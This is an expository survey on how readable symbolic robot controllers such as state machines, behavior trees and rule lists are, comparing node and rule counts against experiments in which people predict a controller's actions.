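# Measuring how readable robot controllers are: size counts and tests of human prediction

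## What it means to read a robot controller

A robot controller is the program that turns what a robot senses, along with any memory it keeps, into its next action. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, researchers call the controller a policy. Some controllers are neural networks, whose behavior depends on many numerical weights. A symbolic controller consists of named conditions and actions that a person can read, such as "if the gripper holds an item, drive home".

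Engineers can write symbolic controllers by hand or produce them through automatic design, in which a search program generates candidate controllers, scores each one in a simulator, and builds new candidates from the best. Researchers often give readability as a reason for searching among symbolic controllers instead of neural networks. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) describes the state machines its method assembled for small wheeled robots as "naturally human-readable". *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) reports that one group evolved behavior trees for a swarm of foraging robots because a human observer could understand them.

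A researcher can support the claim that a controller is readable by counting its parts, on the assumption that fewer parts make it easier to read. A researcher can also give people the controller and a situation, and test whether they can predict what the robot will do. Counting takes far less time and effort than experiments on people, so it matters whether the count can replace the experiment.

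### Four kinds of symbolic controller

In a finite-state machine, each state runs one behavior, and each transition specifies the event that moves the robot from one state to another. The robot is in exactly one state at a time, so the current state works as a small memory of what has happened.

A behavior tree, a format robotics adopted from computer games, has conditions and actions as its leaves and control nodes above them. *Behavior Trees in Action* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2020) describes how it runs. The program sends a signal, called a tick, into the root at a fixed frequency. The signal travels down the tree, and every node it reaches returns success, failure or "running" to its parent. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. A selector node, also called a fallback, instead stops at the first one that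 succeeds or is still running.

A decision tree starts with a test at the root, and each outcome leads to another test or to a leaf that names an action. Each reading of the sensors follows one path through the tree. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) treats behavior trees as close relatives of decision trees that differ mainly in having a "running" status, which lets an action last longer than one tick. A rule list is an ordered set of if-then lines. The first line whose condition holds gives the action, and a default line applies if no condition holds.

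### One foraging robot, written two ways

Take a robot that collects items and brings them to a nest. Its gripper has a sensor for whether it holds an item, its camera reports whether an item is in view, and a floor sensor reports whether it is at the nest. Items that the robot drops at the nest fall through a grate, out of the camera's sight. As a state machine, the controller looks like this:

| State | What the robot does | When it changes state |
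|---|---|---|
| Search | Wanders | Item in view: go to Approach |
| Approach | Drives to the item and closes the gripper | Holding an item: go to Return. Gripper empty and no item in view: go to Search |
| Return | Drives to the nest | At the nest: go to Drop |
| Drop | Opens the gripper | Gripper empty: go to Search |

As a behavior tree, with each node on its own line and children indented under their parent, it looks like this:

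```
Selector
    Sequence
        Holding an item?
        Selector
            Sequence
                At the nest?
                Open the gripper
            Drive to the nest
    Sequence
        Item in view?
        Drive to the item and grasp it
    Wander
```

The state machine has four states and five transitions, nine parts in all. The behavior tree has twelve nodes (five control nodes, three conditions and four actions), or 23 parts if the eleven lines joining them also count. A decision tree for the same job has seven nodes (three tests and four leaves), and a rule list has four lines. The robot behaves almost identically with all four controllers, so a count can only compare controllers of the same kind, and only if everyone counts the same things.

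Now suppose that the gripper is empty, an item is in view and the robot is away from the nest. A person reading the state machine also has to know the current state. If it is Search, only one transition leads out. Its condition holds, so the robot switches to Approach and drives to the item. In the behavior tree, the tick enters the top selector and goes to the upper sequence. "Holding an item?" fails, so the sequence fails and the selector passes the tick to the lower sequence. There "Item in view?" succeeds, the robot drives to the item, and the action returns "running" up to the root. "Wander" never receives a tick. The reader has visited six of the twelve nodes to reach the same action.

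The two versions behave differently if the item slips from the gripper on the way home and rolls out of view. In the behavior tree, both sequences fail, and the robot wanders in search of another item. The state machine stays in Return until the robot reaches the nest, so the robot drives home, opens an empty gripper and only then starts to search. Adding a sixth transition, from Return to Search when the gripper is empty, fixes this. But the five-transition table looks complete, and a reader will probably miss the gap until somebody asks about a lost item.

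Iovino and colleagues argue that an operator can foresee a state machine's next action more easily than a behavior tree's, because the current state's transitions limit what can follow, while a behavior tree can jump to any branch at any tick and so takes more training. They also cite earlier work that calls behavior trees more readable because they do not encode past decisions. Both points hold for the foraging robot. A reader of its state machine needs only one row of the table but must know the history, while a reader of its tree needs no history but must start at the top every time. Neither point is a measurement, since Iovino and colleagues reason about a hypothetical operator, and they call this kind of readability "hard to quantify" and often subjective.

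### Why designers read what a search has produced

A person who writes a controller by hand can usually explain it, but a controller found by automated search has no such author, and the search optimizes only the score it was given. Designers therefore read the controller to find faults, edit it, and judge how the robot will behave outside the simulator.

Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014), in *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, give an unusually full account of all three. Their robot, a 20-gram flapping-wing aircraft with two tiny cameras called the DelFly Explorer, had to find a window in a room and fly through it. They evolved behavior trees in simulation for 150 generations. The best final tree had 32 nodes, and eight remained after they removed the nodes that had no effect on behavior. They could then read the tree as three pieces: turn slightly right by default, turn hard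 right when the walls are close, and turn moderately left when the window detector fires.

The fault was that the tree did not use the window's position in the camera image, so the aircraft could drift off center, lose sight of the window and start its wall-avoiding turn too close to the wall.

At first the tree never got the real aircraft through the window, so the researchers edited it. The real window detector never reached the threshold set by the search, so they loosened that threshold. They also reset the wall-avoidance threshold to suit a smaller room and scaled the turns because the real aircraft turned more tightly than the simulated one. The editing took three flights of about three minutes. Editing a larger tree that they had written by hand (22 nodes in the paper's text, 26 in its summary table) took eight flights.

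The evolved strategy kept a fixed distance from the walls, which lined the aircraft up with a window in the middle of a wall. The researchers therefore predicted that it would do worse with an off-center window or in a room of another size.

After tuning, the evolved tree succeeded in 54 percent of 26 real flights and the handwritten one in 46 percent, a difference of two flights. The smaller tree needed three tuning flights and the larger one eight, which fits the idea that small trees are easier to edit. But this is one pair of trees, and the people who tuned them had also built them. Scheper and colleagues also studied plots of the flight paths alongside the trees, so they cannot separate what they learned by reading the trees from what they learned from the plots. They conclude that the behavior tree increased the designer's understanding, but they base this on their own experience as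 designers. They tested no outside readers, and nobody tried to tune a neural network in the same way.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose much the same three purposes for reading machine learning models more broadly: to fix the causes of bad behavior, to detect faulty mechanisms behind a model's outputs, and to predict problems before they arise. They add that interpretations used this way must make claims that others can reproduce and that could turn out false. "Near a wall, the aircraft turns hard right" is a claim of this kind.

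### Two senses of simulatability

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses *simulatability* to mean how well a person can reproduce what a model does. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton takes this to mean that the person could start with the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. He adds that this involves two requirements, one on the model's total size and one on the computation behind a single output, and that a model can meet one without meeting the other.

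Decision trees best show the gap between working out one output and understanding the whole controller. A full tree with *d* yes-or-no tests on every path has 2^(*d*+1) − 1 nodes, but any one input goes through only *d* tests. The tree has 15 nodes when *d* is 3 and 2,047 when *d* is 10. A reader can still work out any single output of the larger tree in ten steps, but nobody can hold all its nodes in mind.

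The two senses suit different purposes. To say what the foraging robot does at one moment, a reader traces one path. To be sure that it never opens its gripper away from the nest, the reader has to find every place where the gripper opens and everything that leads there. Finding faults and judging behavior in a new environment both rely on reading the whole model. As controllers grow, this gets harder faster than tracing one path does.

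Lipton concludes that no kind of model is readable by nature, since a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that although each rule may be simple, a person can no longer work out the decision by thought alone when there are very many of them. Lipton calls "reasonable time" subjective, but adds that human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. That range is too wide to help someone choose between eight nodes and eighty.

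*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this definition and caps the depth of its decision trees to make them simulatable. A cap limits both the length of each path and the size of the whole tree, but the right cap depends on how much people can follow. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) apply both senses of simulatability to learned policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They object to judging a tree by its node count alone, since a reader does not visit every node to get one action.

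Lipton wrote mainly about models that take one input and return one output. A controller runs in a loop, where each action changes what the robot senses next. If the controller is a state machine, the reader also has to keep track of the current state. Someone can predict each step correctly and still be wrong about where the robot will be in a minute. To predict a swarm, the reader also has to account for the robots' effects on one another.

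### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of checking whether a model is understandable into three levels, by how much of the real situation they keep.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do a real task. For a robot controller, this could mean giving engineers an evolved tree that fails on the real machine and recording how many test flights they need to repair it. It gives the most direct evidence but is the hardest to carry out, because it requires skilled people's time and a working robot. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such a study to compare its results with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. The DelFly work had a real task and real designers but no comparison group.

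Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task. For example, students or paid volunteers look at a diagram and predict the next action. The experimenter can recruit many more of them than engineers, and can vary one thing at a time, such as the number of states. But a volunteer may not read a diagram as an engineer does. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that what a reader needs could depend on the time available and the reader's expertise. Both differ sharply between an operator standing next to a moving robot and a designer who has an afternoon to study the controller.

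Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal quantity, such as the number of nodes in a behavior tree, as a proxy for human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the measure. They also doubt that proxies carry over from one kind of model to another, and ask how one would compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few stored examples. The same difficulty arises in comparing the foraging robot's counts of nine, twelve, seven and four parts. A claim that a controller is readable because it has eight nodes is only as strong as any experiments with people that support it.

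### What a test can ask, and what it can measure

An experiment that tests whether people understand a controller has to ask them questions with right answers. Four kinds of question cover most of what a designer wants to know, and the five-transition state machine above can illustrate each.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | The robot is in Return, away from the nest, and its gripper is empty. What does it do? | It keeps driving to the nest |
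| Answer a counterfactual | The robot is in Approach with an empty gripper and drives toward an item. What if the item were out of view? | It would go to Search and wander |
| Check a claim | True or false: the robot opens its gripper only at the nest | True, because only Drop opens it and only arrival at the nest leads to Drop |
| Find a fault | The robot sometimes crosses the arena with nothing in its gripper. Why? | Return has no exit for a lost item |

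Doshi-Velez and Kim call the prediction task forward simulation. In their version of the counterfactual task, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people an edited input and asked for the new output, which is easier to run and score with many participants. Finding errors is one of the real tasks in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. It is the hardest of the four to score, because a reader can describe a fault in many ways and may find one that the experimenter missed.

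The usual measures are correctness, time, confidence and self-rating. Correctness needs to be compared with guessing, which gives 50 percent on true-or-false questions and 25 percent when the robot has four possible actions. Time has to be considered together with correctness, since a fast wrong answer doesn't show that a controller is readable. Confidence is also most useful alongside correctness, because the two together identify readers who are sure but wrong. For a self-rating, people say how clear they found the controller, often on a scale from 1 to 7. This is the easiest measure to collect, and the only one of the four that doesn't require asking questions about the controller's behavior.

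Hase and Bansal tested whether such ratings track how accurately people predict a model's output. They used neural networks that classified movie reviews and personal income records, and five methods for explaining the networks' outputs. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics predicted what a network would output, then received explanations and predicted again. The researchers chose cases so that the network was right and wrong equally often, which kept participants from scoring well by ignoring the network and giving the answer they thought was correct.

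Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system gave its output. On the income data, an explanation that combined several methods had one of the highest average ratings, 5.10, but accuracy rose by only 0.33 percentage points, plus or minus about ten. An explanation built around the most similar known case had the lowest rating on that data, 4.20, but it raised accuracy on the counterfactual questions by about 9.5 points over both kinds of data. Ratings and accuracy did agree for the best-rated method on the income data, which was also the one that clearly improved accuracy there. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in correct answers of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal note that they have not shown there is no link, and with intervals this wide, a modest one could exist.

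Those participants read explanations of neural networks rather than a robot's state machine, but the same caution applies. A reader will probably call the foraging table clear, since the states have plain names and the robot does what a sensible forager would do. Asked what happens when an item slips from the gripper, the same reader may answer that the robot goes back to searching, because that is what it ought to do. The balanced cases in Hase and Bansal's design guard against this kind of answer. A test of a robot controller likewise needs enough situations in which the controller does something that a reader would not guess from its labels.

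## Size metrics and how robotics papers use them

A search program can compute a size metric from a controller's text or diagram for every candidate it generates. Researchers who work on symbolic controllers have several such counts to choose from, and the foraging robot shows how they differ. Its rule list looks like this:

```
if holding an item and at the nest: open the gripper
else if holding an item: drive to the nest
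else if an item is in view: drive to it and grasp it
else: wander
```

| Metric | Formula | Foraging robot | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | All nodes in the tree | Behavior tree 12, decision tree 7 | How the nodes fit together |
| Depth | Links on the longest path from root to leaf | Behavior tree 4, decision tree 2 | How wide the tree is |
| States plus transitions | *S* + *T* | State machine 4 + 5 = 9 | How long each transition's condition is |
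| Rules and literals | *R* rules; literals = sum of the conditions in all rules | Rule list 4 and 4 | The order of the rules |
| Average decision path length | (*C*₁ + … + *C*ₖ) / *K* | Decision tree 2, rule list 2.75 | How often the robot takes each path |
| Cyclomatic complexity | *a* + *s* − *n* + 1 | State machine 2 | The size of any behavior tree |

A literal is one yes-or-no condition inside a rule. In the path-length formula, *K* is the number of routes to a decision and each *C* is the number of conditions a reader checks along one route. In the last formula, *a* is the number of arrows in the diagram, *n* is the number of nodes and *s* is the number of end points, which have no arrow leading out.

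A tree's node count depends on how thoroughly someone has removed its redundant nodes. The DelFly tree went from 32 nodes to eight this way and behaved the same. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) shows a decision tree that an earlier method learned for the video game Pong. At least four of its roughly thirty tests lead to the same action whatever the result.

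Depth does not measure width, so a selector with fifty children has the same depth as a selector with two. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) therefore used two measures together for formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold and during which time interval. They used the depth of a formula's syntax tree to capture nesting and the number of symbols to capture length.

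The foraging rule list has only four literals because each line relies on the lines above it. The third line applies only when the gripper is empty, although it doesn't mention the gripper. To make every line readable on its own, a designer would have to write out the missing conditions: holding and at the nest, holding and not at the nest, not holding and item in view, not holding and no item in view. That version still has four rules, but it has eight literals, even though the reader has less to remember.

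Average decision path length comes closest to what a person does when working out a single action. In the foraging decision tree, every route takes two tests, so the average is 2. In the rule list, a reader who rejects a line at its first false condition checks two conditions to reach the first action and three to reach each of the others, which averages 2.75. If the reader checks every condition in a line before rejecting it, the average is 3.25. The formula gives each route the same weight, even though a real robot might wander for a minute and open its gripper for a second.

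For the foraging state machine, cyclomatic complexity is 5 + 0 − 4 + 1 = 2, which matches its two loops, one from Search to Approach and back, the other the full round through the nest. The sixth transition, which repairs the lost-item fault, raises the complexity to 3 and the total of states and transitions from 9 to 10, so fixing the controller makes both numbers worse. The formula doesn't measure the size of behavior trees, because researchers first convert the tree into a graph with one entry and one exit, and every tree then scores 1, however many nodes it has. They use the score to measure modularity, or how easily someone can change one part without touching the rest.

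### Behavior trees against state machines

Iovino and colleagues are the most explicit about using counts to measure readability. In the 2025 journal version of their comparison of behavior trees and state machines, they define readability as how easily a human operator can understand and debug a robot's behavior by examining the layout of its controller. They then count the parts in both kinds of controller for the same task, in which a wheeled robot with an arm drives to a cube, picks it up, drives to a delivery table and puts it down.

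Their trees follow a method called backchaining. The designer starts from the goal, "cube at the delivery table", and pairs that condition with the action that achieves it. The action has its own conditions (the robot must hold the cube and be at the table), and the designer pairs each of those with an action, continuing until no condition remains unmet. A tree with *M* actions then has about *M* conditions, *M* selectors that join each condition to its action, and *M*/2 sequences. That makes 3.5*M* nodes. A tree has one fewer link than nodes, so nodes and links total 7*M* − 1.

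Their state machine has a state for each action, an end state for success and one extra state that checks the situation and selects where to resume after a failure. Each of the *M* + 1 working states has an arrow back to itself for "still running". Another *M* arrows lead from the actions to the extra state when something fails, *M* lead from there back to the actions, *M* connect each action to the next state in the sequence, and one leads from the extra state to success. The total is 4*M* + 2 arrows and *M* + 2 states, or 5*M* + 4 elements. Each state that must be reachable from everywhere, such as one that recharges the battery, adds *M* − 1 arrows.

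With four actions the tree has 27 elements and the state machine 24, so the state machine is slightly smaller. Iovino and colleagues also report a count of what they call active elements, the ones a designer can manipulate. In a tree these are the nodes alone. In a state machine the arrows count too, because a programmer has to code each one. By this rule the tree has 14 elements and the state machine still has 24. They repeated the counts as they made the task harder:

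| Task | All elements, tree / state machine | Active elements, tree / state machine | Cyclomatic complexity, tree / state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch one cube | 27 / 24 | 14 / 24 | 1 / 14 |
| Add recharging | 35 / 32 | 18 / 32 | 1 / 20 |
| Add docking at the end | 41 / 38 | 21 / 38 | 1 / 24 |
| Find and fetch five cubes, then dock | 153 / 114 | 77 / 114 | 1 / 68 |
| Add recharging to the five-cube task | 159 / 140 | 80 / 140 | 1 / 92 |

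The state machine is smaller in every row of the first count, and the tree is smaller in every row of the second. Which format looks more readable therefore depends on whether the links in a tree are counted. It makes sense to leave them out when measuring how hard a controller is to edit, since a link comes with the node it leads to. But someone reading the controller has to follow the links in either diagram. Counting active elements is therefore a better measure for editing than for reading, although Iovino and colleagues list both counts under readability.

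In the table, adding recharging to the five-cube task took six more elements in the tree and 26 more in the state machine, which needed an arrow to the new state from nearly every other one. The formulas suggest, as a rough rule, that the tree is smaller by the first count when two states must be reachable from everywhere. If those states are recharging and an emergency stop, for example, the state machine has 5*M* + 4 + 2(*M* − 1) = 7*M* + 2 elements, three more than the tree at any size. None of the tasks in the table had more than one such state.

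The method used to build a controller matters as much as its format. Iovino and colleagues show the tree that an evolutionary search would probably produce for the one-cube task. It has nine nodes and eight links, or 17 elements instead of 27, and they say it has the same ability to react to disturbances. They also work out a third design, a state machine with smaller state machines nested inside it, which behaves exactly like the backchained tree. By their formula, it has 141 elements for four actions. The smallest controller, a plain chain of four actions with five states and four arrows, is also the least capable, because it succeeds only if every action goes right the first time.

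Iovino and colleagues write that counting elements is not strictly a metric and that they use it to show how a structure grows with its task. Although the active-element count favors trees, they think an operator can follow a state machine more easily, but they expect the state machine to lose this advantage as its arrows multiply and cross. Two aids can make a tree easier to read without changing any of the counts. The designer can fold a whole branch into a single named node, and software can color the nodes while the robot runs to show the operator which one is active.

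Their diagrams of the five-cube controllers illustrate the problem. The tree diagram folds each cube's branch into one node, leaving 15 of the 80 nodes. The state machine diagram omits the arrows, according to the caption to improve readability. Both diagrams therefore show far fewer elements than the 159 and 140 listed in the table.

The 2025 version adds an explanation for the lack of a user study. It argues that such a study would have to be large, and that its results would be hard to generalize because they would depend on the task and the users' expertise. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but the paper's size counts have a similar weakness, since they depend on the method for building the tree and the rule for what to include. And if expertise changes which format people read better, a designer choosing a format for factory operators would want to know that.

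### What a named part can hide

A count treats every node or state as one unit, whatever is inside it. In the cube task, "Pick" is a single action node, but it relies on a program that plans the arm's path and a method that computes where the gripper should take hold. "Move to" stands for an entire navigation system. Counting this way is reasonable if the reader only wants to know which skill the robot will use next, but the diagram doesn't show whether the arm will hit a shelf.

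Even the switching logic can be missing from a state machine's diagram. In the kind of state machine that Iovino and colleagues built, the code of every state has to repeat the check that triggers recharging. In their pseudocode for one state, a comment says that a low battery should send the robot to recharge, but the line below it, as printed, does so when the battery is *not* low. This is probably an error in the paper and not in the robot, which recharged correctly in their tests. Such a mistake would not show in the diagram or change the size count.

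Emunds and colleagues deliberately take this kind of hiding further. They work with Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots at sharks and enemy submarines, and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. An earlier system, NUDGE, plays it with 16 logical rules that choose the joystick action directly, such as firing left when the submarine faces left and an enemy is visible on that side at the same depth. In the new system, NEXUS, a short program chooses among three skills (surface, fight enemies, rescue divers), and a separate neural network for each skill chooses the joystick action. A language model drafted the program from the game's manual, and the researchers corrected it.

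In the simplest version the program tells the submarine to surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and fights if none of these conditions holds. A second version, which Emunds and colleagues call neuro-symbolic, uses rules only to say which skills are allowed, and a further neural network picks one of them. They measured both against NUDGE:

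| Controller | Rules | Literals | Average decision path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE, rules choose the joystick action | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules limit the skills and a network chooses | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Emunds and colleagues count path lengths differently for NUDGE and NEXUS. For NUDGE, they assume that a reader checks every condition in a rule before rejecting it, so reaching the last rule takes all 46 checks. For NEXUS, they let the reader stop as soon as the answer is clear. A reader of NUDGE's rules could also stop early, because one false condition is enough to reject a rule. In the best case, each rejected rule would take one check, and the average would fall to (120 + 46) / 16, or about 10.4. NEXUS's paths would still be shorter, by a factor of between three and eight.

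The comparison between the two versions of NEXUS is more troubling for the metrics. The neuro-symbolic version scores better in all three columns, although Emunds and colleagues describe its choices as only partially interpretable and recommend the other version to people who care most about interpretability. It scores better because the metrics count the network's choice as zero rules and zero checks. Emunds and colleagues report that the submarine surfaced in about 70 percent of the steps where the rules allowed it, and rescued divers in about 30 percent of the steps where the rules allowed that. Someone who read the rules and always predicted a rescue when one was allowed would be wrong more than two times in three.

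Even the simplest version lets a reader predict only the skill. Four rules are enough to tell that the submarine will now fight, but not whether it will dive, turn or fire. NUDGE's 16 rules are enough to predict which of these it will do. The size counts also leave out the thresholds behind conditions such as "oxygen low" and "enemy close", which the researchers set by hand.

Emunds and colleagues present their numbers as a measure of simulatability in Lipton's sense, but to simulate NEXUS a person would also have to work through its neural networks. They acknowledge that the metrics cover only the rule layer and that their claims concern why the system selects a skill and what it trained the skill to do. They leave a user study for future work. They also argue that three or four conditions fit well within human working memory, citing the estimate of seven items, plus or minus two. That estimate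 makes it plausible that a person could keep the rules in mind, but it doesn't establish whether the person could then predict what the submarine will do.

The sizes of the NEXUS and NUDGE programs can't be compared directly because they describe different things, but the case for NEXUS is still reasonable. Rules that choose individual joystick actions get long quickly, as the thirty-test Pong tree shows. The short NEXUS program may well be better for a designer who wants to change the submarine's priorities, since they are faster to find in four lines than in 16.

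### Why swarm controllers are small

In swarm robotics, many simple robots run the same controller, and the group's behavior comes from their interactions. The AutoMoDe family of methods, which Francesca and colleagues began, builds such controllers from ready-made parts. In *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (2020), Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues compare two of these methods. Chocolate produces state machines with at most four states and at most four outgoing transitions from each. Maple produces behavior trees with at most four branches, each made of a selector, one condition and one action. Ligot and colleagues chose Maple's limit of four to match Chocolate's. *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024) describes a later method, Pistacchio, with the same limits as Chocolate.

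These limits are meant to help controllers work outside simulation, not to make them easier to read. Programs that design controllers in simulation tend to produce ones that rely on quirks of the simulator and fail on real robots. Francesca and colleagues suspected that neural networks are especially prone to this because they can represent almost any behavior. A search restricted to a few combinations of fixed parts is less able to fit these quirks. The idea comes from statistics, where a simpler model often predicts new data better than a flexible one that has fitted the noise in its sample.

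Ligot and colleagues tested this with groups of 20 small wheeled robots. Each method designed ten controllers per task, with a budget of 50,000 simulation runs, and every controller then ran once in simulation and once on the real robots. When the task was to gather on one of two black spots, a neural network with 50 evolved weights did significantly better than both Maple and Chocolate in simulation, but significantly worse than both on the real robots. In a foraging task, the three methods did about equally well in simulation, and the neural network again did worst on the real robots. This is good evidence that tightly limiting the structure of controllers helps them keep their performance when they move from simulation to real robots, but the experiment did not test how many states a person can follow.

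The two limits of four also allow controllers of different sizes. The largest Chocolate machine has four states and 16 transitions, or 20 elements in all. The largest Maple tree has 13 nodes and 12 links, or 25 elements. If the tree's links aren't counted, it has 13 elements and is smaller than the machine, as in the cube task. Depth doesn't help compare sizes here, because every Maple tree has a depth of two, whether it has one branch or four.

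Both methods draw on the same 12 parts: six behaviors, such as exploring, stopping or moving toward the light, and six conditions. Many of the parts contain numbers that the search adjusts. For example, the condition "gray floor" holds with probability *β* when the robot is on gray ground. A robot checks ten times a second, so it will almost certainly react within a second if *β* is 0.3, but has only about a 10 percent chance of doing so if *β* is 0.01. The diagrams of these two controllers would differ only in that number. Another condition holds with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(*η*(*ξ* − *n*))), where *n* is the number of other robots nearby, *ξ* is the number at which the probability is one half, and *η* sets how sharply the probability rises around that point.

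A full Chocolate machine can contain up to 36 adjustable numbers, two for each of the 16 transitions and one for each state. The neural network had 50, so the two are not far apart by this measure. Even with the machine in hand, a person can only say how likely each of the robot's next actions is. Unlike the network's numbers, though, those in a Chocolate machine belong to parts with names like "black floor" and "attraction". If these machines are easier to read than a small neural network, the names may well explain more of the difference than the size does, and a count of states can't separate the two effects.

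A node count also doesn't show that the top node of a Maple tree has memory, so it resumes at the branch where it stopped instead of starting again from the left. Ligot and colleagues needed this because their behaviors, such as exploring, never finish and so never return success or failure. Readers therefore have to know which branch is active, much as they would with a state machine, and lose the main convenience of ordinary behavior trees.

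The amount of behavior in a single node also varies between research groups. Jones and colleagues (2018), whose work Ligot and colleagues discuss, also used behavior trees for swarms, but their action nodes were single commands such as "move forward" or "turn left". It would take several of these to match one Maple node that moves a robot toward the light while avoiding obstacles. Eight nodes therefore describe much less behavior in their system than in Maple.

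Ligot and colleagues explain the controllers through their own descriptions of what the swarms do. In the foraging task, most of the Maple and Chocolate swarms explored at random until they found food, then headed for the light to get home. Three of the ten Chocolate controllers had a cleverer strategy, making the robots leave the nest as soon as they entered it. But they describe the neural network's swarms just as clearly. Those robots drove in circles that passed through the food and the nest, and the circles shrank on the real robots. Ligot and colleagues presumably learned this by watching the robots, since it is hard to infer circular motion from the network's 50 weights. A clear description of a swarm's behavior is therefore weak evidence that its controller is readable.

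### How often anyone checks

Swarm researchers sometimes claim in a paper's title that their behaviors or controllers are understandable. The bibliography of *Designing robot swarms* (2024) includes *Onboard evolution of understandable swarm behaviors* and *Automatic extraction of understandable controllers from video observations of swarm behaviors*. In a neighboring field, Siu and colleagues measured how often papers that make such claims support them.

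They studied temporal logic, which engineers use to specify what a robot must always do, must eventually do or must never do. They searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined the phrase "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search found 38 papers, 25 of which claimed that people could understand formal specifications. They gave each of the 25 two scores. For the first, a paper earned one point for citing social science that supported its approach and another for building the cited findings into its method. For the second, it earned one point for an experiment in which people other than the paper's authors interpreted the specifications.

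Twenty-two of the papers scored 0 for using research on people, three scored 1 and none scored 2. All 25 scored 0 for the experiment. Siu and colleagues write that the field seems to call a formula "interpretable" if most of its numbers have a stated meaning. Sometimes the formula must also not be too large or complex, though nobody specifies a limit. They found one explicit attempt to make learned specifications easier to read. It aimed for concise decision trees, which they considered a sensible rule of thumb without evidence behind it.

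A single search in one database will miss papers that use other words, and it may well miss experiments by researchers who were studying how people reason and had no method to promote. Siu and colleagues discuss several such experiments, all with people trained in formal methods. The audit also covers only temporal logic, so we can't assume its rate of zero in 25 holds for behavior trees or swarm controllers. Within that scope the result is stark, and it led Siu and colleagues to run their own experiment with 62 participants.

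## Experiments that vary the size of decision trees, rule sets and linear models

In several experiments, machine learning researchers have varied the size of a readable model and questioned the people who read it. The models sort animals into classes, recommend food to imaginary aliens, estimate apartment prices or pick moves in a board game, but none controls a robot. Readers never have to remember a robot's state or predict what it will sense next, so the results apply mainly to the simplest part of reading a controller, which is working out what action it takes in a given situation.

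### How deep in the tree the answer lies

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, questioned 69 people about decision trees that sort animals into classes such as bird, fish and reptile. Most were computer science students or data-mining experts. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and 4 to 20 nodes, and each one stayed on the screen while people answered. Four of the tasks had right answers:

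| Task | What people did | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Named the class the tree gives to an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Said which properties would have to change for the tree to give another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

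Piltaver and colleagues varied the number of leaves in decision trees, the number of branches at each test, and question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to find the answer. Question depth mattered most. In the classify task, they made 18 comparisons in which question depth rose by one level and the other two properties stayed fixed. At the greater depth, people took significantly longer in 13 comparisons and rated the question significantly harder in 16, but they were right just as often. In the other three tasks, people answered correctly less often as question depth increased, but the differences were never statistically significant.

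Adding leaves also slowed people down, but only on nontrivial questions. If the answer is near the root, the rest of the tree makes little difference. The gap between the two effects was narrower for the validating and discovering tasks, which require looking through more of the tree.

People also rated how hard each of 11 whole trees was to comprehend, and the number of leaves predicted these ratings best. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes, 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of branches at each test. This fits Lipton's distinction between grasping a whole model and working out one output, since the length of the path predicts how long people take to work out one answer.

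Piltaver and colleagues proposed two new metrics to combine these findings. The first adds up the depths of all the leaves. The second counts the branches at every test on the path to each leaf and adds up these counts over all leaves. The foraging robot's decision tree scores 8 on the first (four leaves at depth 2) and 16 on the second. Their correlations with the ratings were 0.74 and 0.90, so neither beat a plain count of leaves. Their advantage is that a designer can weight each leaf. Weighting leaves by how many animals reached them raised the second metric's correlation to 0.94. A roboticist could use weights to reflect that a foraging robot wanders far more often than it opens its gripper.

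Some differences unrelated to size mattered about as much as size did. People compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible than the other. On average, a tree with 4 leaves scored 1.92 against one with 10. A tree with meaningful names scored 1.54 against the same tree with meaningless ones, and a diagram scored 2.31 against plain text. These scores are opinions, but a test of negation also measured whether people answered correctly. People were slower and more often wrong when the statement they had to check contained a "not", and this effect was larger than that of depth, leaves or branches. Negation adds at most one symbol to a size count, and none in the foraging rule list, where the order of the lines implies it.

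Accuracy also varied with experience. Experts answered 96 percent of the explain questions correctly and students 83 percent. In the discover task, experts scored 89 percent and students 64 percent. Piltaver and colleagues warn that surveys of students alone could be biased.

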